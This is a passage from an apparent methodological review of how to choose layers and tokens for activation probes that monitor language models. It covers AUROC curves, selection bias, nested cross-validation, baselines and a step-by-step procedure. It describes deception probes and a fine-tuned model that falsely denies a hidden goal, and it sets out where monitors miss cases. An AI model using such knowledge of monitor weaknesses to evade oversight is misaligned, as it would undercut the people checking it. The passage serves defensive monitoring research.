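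*Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (Du and Hu, 2026) studies questions with no valid answer, such as "What is 84 ÷ 0?" In a pilot study of three models, the probe's AUROC for Qwen-7B reached 0.963 at layers 17 to 19 and fell to 0.845 at the last layer. For Mistral-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, it stayed close to its middle-layer peak. The probe first removed the main directions in which answerable questions vary, so the AUROC of an ordinary linear probe might fall less in Qwen-7B.

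| Property | Model | Layers tested | Best layer | AUROC there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth of an answer (TruthfulQA) | Llama 3.1 8B | All 32 | 13 | 0.914 |
| Truth of an answer (TruthfulQA) | Mistral 7B | All 32 | 16 | 0.904 |
| Truth of an answer (TruthfulQA) | Qwen2.5 7B | All 28 | 19 | 0.915 |
| Correctness of code not yet written | Qwen3-4B | 29 to 36 | 30 | 0.878 |
| Unanswerable maths question | Qwen-7B | Mostly early, middle and last | 17 to 19 | 0.963 |

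A probe's average score for a property can hide cases that it misses. In a later test by Du and Hu at a single middle layer, a simple probe on Mistral-7B had an AUROC of 0.997 for division by zero but only 0.554 for inverting a matrix that has no inverse. In their pilot, simple cases like division by zero seemed to become readable earlier in the network than cases that take several steps to check, so one layer may not suit every case that a monitor has to catch.

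Deception probes follow a similar curve. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) tested models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on deceptive and honest arguments. Probe accuracy was near chance in the early layers, peaked in the middle and declined slightly afterwards. The early layers are a poor choice for most of these properties, but the loss from using the last layer varies from almost nothing to 12 points of AUROC.

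### Why the best layer looks better than it is

Choosing the layer with the highest test score makes the score too optimistic, because the winner is partly the layer with the luckiest error. Suppose that all 36 layers of a model have a true AUROC of 0.80, and that each measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.02. The largest of 36 normal errors is on average 2.12 standard deviations above zero, so the best layer will appear to score about

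$$0.80 + 2.12 \times 0.02 \approx 0.84.$$

On new data, it would score 0.80 again.

In practice, probes at different layers are scored on the same test examples, so their errors are correlated. If the errors for every pair of layers have correlation $\rho$, the excess shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. At $\rho = 0.9$, the best layer would appear to score about 0.813.

Nested cross-validation avoids this bias by testing the whole procedure, including the choice of layer, on examples that played no part in the choice. Di Cicco's version worked as follows:

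1. Set aside a random 20% of the tasks as a test set.
2. Split the remaining 80% into five parts. Train probes on four parts and score them on the fifth, rotating through all five, for every combination of layer and weight penalty.
3. Choose the combination with the best average score and retrain that probe on the full 80%.
4. Score it once on the test set.
5. Repeat all of this with 50 different random splits and average the test scores.

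The average AUROC was 0.881. Layer 30 was best in only 16 of the 50 splits, layer 29 in 13 and layer 33 in 8. The best layer varied across splits because the layers were nearly tied, so the choice mattered little. When two layers differ by less than the measurement error, there is no reason to prefer the one that scored higher.

The published margin of error, ±0.008, measures how much the average varies across random splits of the same 444 tasks. For a new set of tasks of the same size, a margin of about ±0.03 is more realistic.

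A similar problem arises when a property is so easy to read that probes at many layers score almost perfectly. Jiang points out that the "best layer" is then whichever tied layer the software picks. Aiersilan's linear probe for Llama 3.1 8B peaked at layer 32, the last layer, because of such a tie on a synthetic dataset of true and false statements.

Nested cross-validation with random splits doesn't protect against a change in the data, because the test examples are of the same kind as the training examples. For a monitor, it would be better to hold out a whole source of data in each split, such as one type of task or all the long conversations, and choose the layer using the rest.

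### One layer, several layers or all of them

The main results in *How Much is Left?* come from a linear probe that reads all layers at once. On Qwen3-4B, that probe predicted the remaining length of an answer better than every single-layer probe.

A joint probe can combine layers in ways that separate probes cannot. Suppose that layer 10 holds $y + n$, where $y$ is the property and $n$ is unrelated, and that layer 20 holds only $n$. A joint probe can subtract layer 20 from layer 10 and recover $y$ exactly. Averaging the scores of two separate probes doesn't help, because the layer 10 probe can't remove $n$ and the layer 20 probe has no information about $y$. In a transformer, the difference between the residual stream at two layers is the sum of the outputs of the blocks between them, so a joint probe can also use that sum.

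The disadvantage of the all-layers probe is its number of inputs, which for Qwen3-4B is about 95,000, compared with 2,560 for a single layer. The output-length study had enough data to fit a probe this large because it used every token of several thousand answers as a training example. With a few hundred labelled examples, fitting so many weights could easily do more harm than good.

Hollinsworth and colleagues used six layers spread evenly from 30% to 90% of depth. On Kimi K3, separate linear probes with averaged scores reached an AUROC of 0.89, separate nonlinear probes reached 0.94, and probes that combined the layers reached 0.98. On the other larger models, the four designs' AUROCs were within 0.05 of one another.

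The improvement on Kimi K3 may not come from combining layers, because the joint probes also read many tokens while the separate ones read only one. Running the same joint probe on a single layer would show how much the extra layers contribute.

Averaging probes from different layers mostly protects against choosing a bad layer. If the errors of probes on six equally good layers have a correlation of 0.9, averaging reduces their variance by only 8%. But if accuracy dips at one of the six layers, the probes on the other five can still detect the property.

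A single layer can also be enough. Kramár and colleagues read only one layer from the middle of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their best probes classified requests about as well as the model itself did when prompted to classify the same requests, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

### A dip belongs to a property, not to a layer

In Llama-3.3-70B, the accuracy of Bogdan's probes for relations between words dipped at layers 17 to 24, but those layers aren't necessarily a poor choice for other properties. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) used probes to predict whether the same model was about to ask a clarifying question instead of answering. The probes read the last token of 100 prompts at every fourth layer.

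| Layer | Clarifying question, balanced accuracy | Word relations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 | Before the first peak |
| 20 | 0.74 | In the dip |
| 36 to 76 | 0.83 to 0.87 | After the second peak |

Accuracy for the clarifying question was highest in layers after both of Bogdan's peaks, so different layers are best for the two properties. The evidence about the dip is weaker because, with 100 prompts, each score has a standard error of about four points, which could hide a shallow dip around layer 20.

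In the speech model wav2vec 2.0, the best layers for word meaning were in the middle of the range where results for phones (individual speech sounds) dipped. A developer therefore needs layer-by-layer results for the property the monitor will detect, or at least for a very similar one.

The width of a dip also matters when choosing which layers to test. Bogdan's dip covers 10% of the network's depth, and the six layers that Hollinsworth and colleagues used are spaced 12% apart, so at most one of them could fall inside a dip that wide. Someone who tests only the middle layer could land in a dip and have no other layer to compare it with.

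### What the prompt already gives away

A probe may do well because it picks up something obvious about the prompt, such as its length. Length alone predicted Di Cicco's code results with an AUROC of 0.657. After the linear effect of length was removed from the activations, the probe still reached 0.842, so length explains only a small part of its success.

However, length is a poor measure of difficulty, and the tasks ranged from easy to hard. The probe could be detecting only that a task is hard for any model, and nothing specific to this model's chance of success.

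Jalal-Kamali used a stronger baseline, training the same kind of probe on the activations of Llama-3.2-1B, a small model that was given the prompts but did not generate the responses. That probe scored 0.72. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the score of 0.74 at layer 20 is hardly better than this baseline, while the later plateau is well above it.

In the output-length study, a regression on the length and vocabulary of the prompt reduced the error in predicting an answer's total length from 58.7 to 50.5 tokens. A linear probe at the end of the prompt reduced the error from 58.7 to 42.3 tokens, so the prompt's length and vocabulary alone were enough to get about half of the probe's improvement. These figures are for Llama 3.1 8B on school maths problems.

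A monitor can be useful without beating such a baseline, since flagging hard tasks could be helpful. But if a simple text classifier does equally well, there is little reason to read the activations. The baseline matters most when the monitor is meant to detect something the text does not reveal.

Hollinsworth and colleagues tested a probe on two fine-tuned models that both denied having the same hidden goal. The denial was true for one model and false for the other, and the probe distinguished them with an AUROC of 0.995. No monitor could do this from the text alone. However, fine-tuning may also have changed the activations in ways unrelated to lying, and the probe may have detected those changes.

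### Predicting a good layer without training probes

Training a probe at every layer requires labelled examples, and testing several token positions multiplies the work. In *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026) tried to find good layers and tokens without labels. Their method uses the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which estimates how a small change at one layer would change the final layer, averaged over many texts. The lens uses this estimate to map an activation from the earlier layer into the final layer's space, where the model's output matrix turns it into a probability for each word.

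To find a property, they chose a set $V$ of words that express it, such as "left" and "up" for direction of movement. The loudness of an activation is

$$\log \sum_{v \in V} p_v,$$

where $p_v$ is the probability that the lens gives to word $v$. They then chose the layer with the highest average loudness.

The test used two models that reason through small mazes, with probes that predict the next move. In Qwen3.6-35B, the loudest layer, 27, was the best for probing, though layer 19 was equally good for linear probes. In GPT-OSS-20B, the loudest layer was 15, where a linear probe scored 0.800, against 0.818 at the best layer, 17. Accuracy barely changed between layers 11 and 20 of that model, so taking the middle layer would have worked about as well.

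Loudness was more useful for choosing tokens. At every layer, probes were more accurate on loud tokens than on random ones, by 0.12 to 0.16 in GPT-OSS-20B and by up to 0.25 in Qwen3.6-35B. Loudness still predicted accuracy after Dimofte and colleagues removed all direction words and their immediate neighbours. For this property, the choice of token mattered much more than the choice between middle layers.

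The study is still in progress and covers one main property, which is easy to express in words. It is unclear which words to list for a state like deception, where the model may be about to write words that suggest the opposite. A more cautious approach would use loudness to narrow the search, then train probes on the few layers and tokens that remain.

### Readable, but not necessarily used

A high probe score doesn't show that the model uses the information. In pretrained models, Jiang found that the layer with the most accurate probe was several blocks later than the layer where deleting the probe's direction did the most damage. The two layers still differed when Jiang deleted whole sets of directions instead.

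The models often answered unanswerable questions even when they represented that the questions had no valid answer. Du and Hu compared the direction for recognising such questions with the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests, which earlier work had linked to refusals. The average cosine between them was only 0.087. A probe for recognition can therefore flag an unanswerable question, but it gives little indication of whether the model will invent an answer.

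Changing the activations gives better evidence that a model uses a direction than probe accuracy does. Jalal-Kamali removed the direction associated with clarifying questions from every layer of Llama-3.3-70B. The number of prompts on which the model asked a clarifying question fell from 21 to 9 out of 50, and from 23 to 5 in a repeat on the other 50. Removing a random direction had almost no effect.

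A monitor can work without evidence that the model uses the probed signal to produce the behaviour, because the signal only needs to correlate with the behaviour. But if the model doesn't use the signal, there is less reason to expect the correlation to hold on new inputs. Tests on unfamiliar data are necessary either way, because even a direction that affects the behaviour may be only one of several causes.

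### A short procedure

1. Define the behaviour precisely and set the highest acceptable false-alarm rate. Collect examples from the deployed model itself, and include plenty of harmless inputs.
2. Set aside two groups of data that differ from the training data in realistic ways, such as topic or length. Use one to choose the layer and threshold, and keep the other for a single final test.
3. Choose a few plausible token positions. Train linear probes there on about six layers between 30% and 90% of depth, with standardised activations and a separate weight penalty for each layer.
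4. Train a baseline on the prompt alone, preferably including the activations of a small unrelated model.
5. Compare recall at the chosen false-alarm rate, separately for each important type of case. Treat layers within the measurement error as tied, and prefer one with good neighbours on both sides to an isolated peak.
6. If accuracy falls between two good layers, test the layers in between and avoid the dip. The four changes to the probe that help distinguish recoding, lack of data, pooling and real loss can show whether a better probe would fix it.
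7. Try averaging or combining several layers, and keep the more complicated probe only if it catches more on the data for choosing the layer.
8. Fix the layer and threshold, then run the final test once. Repeat the procedure whenever the model changes, because retraining can move the best layer.
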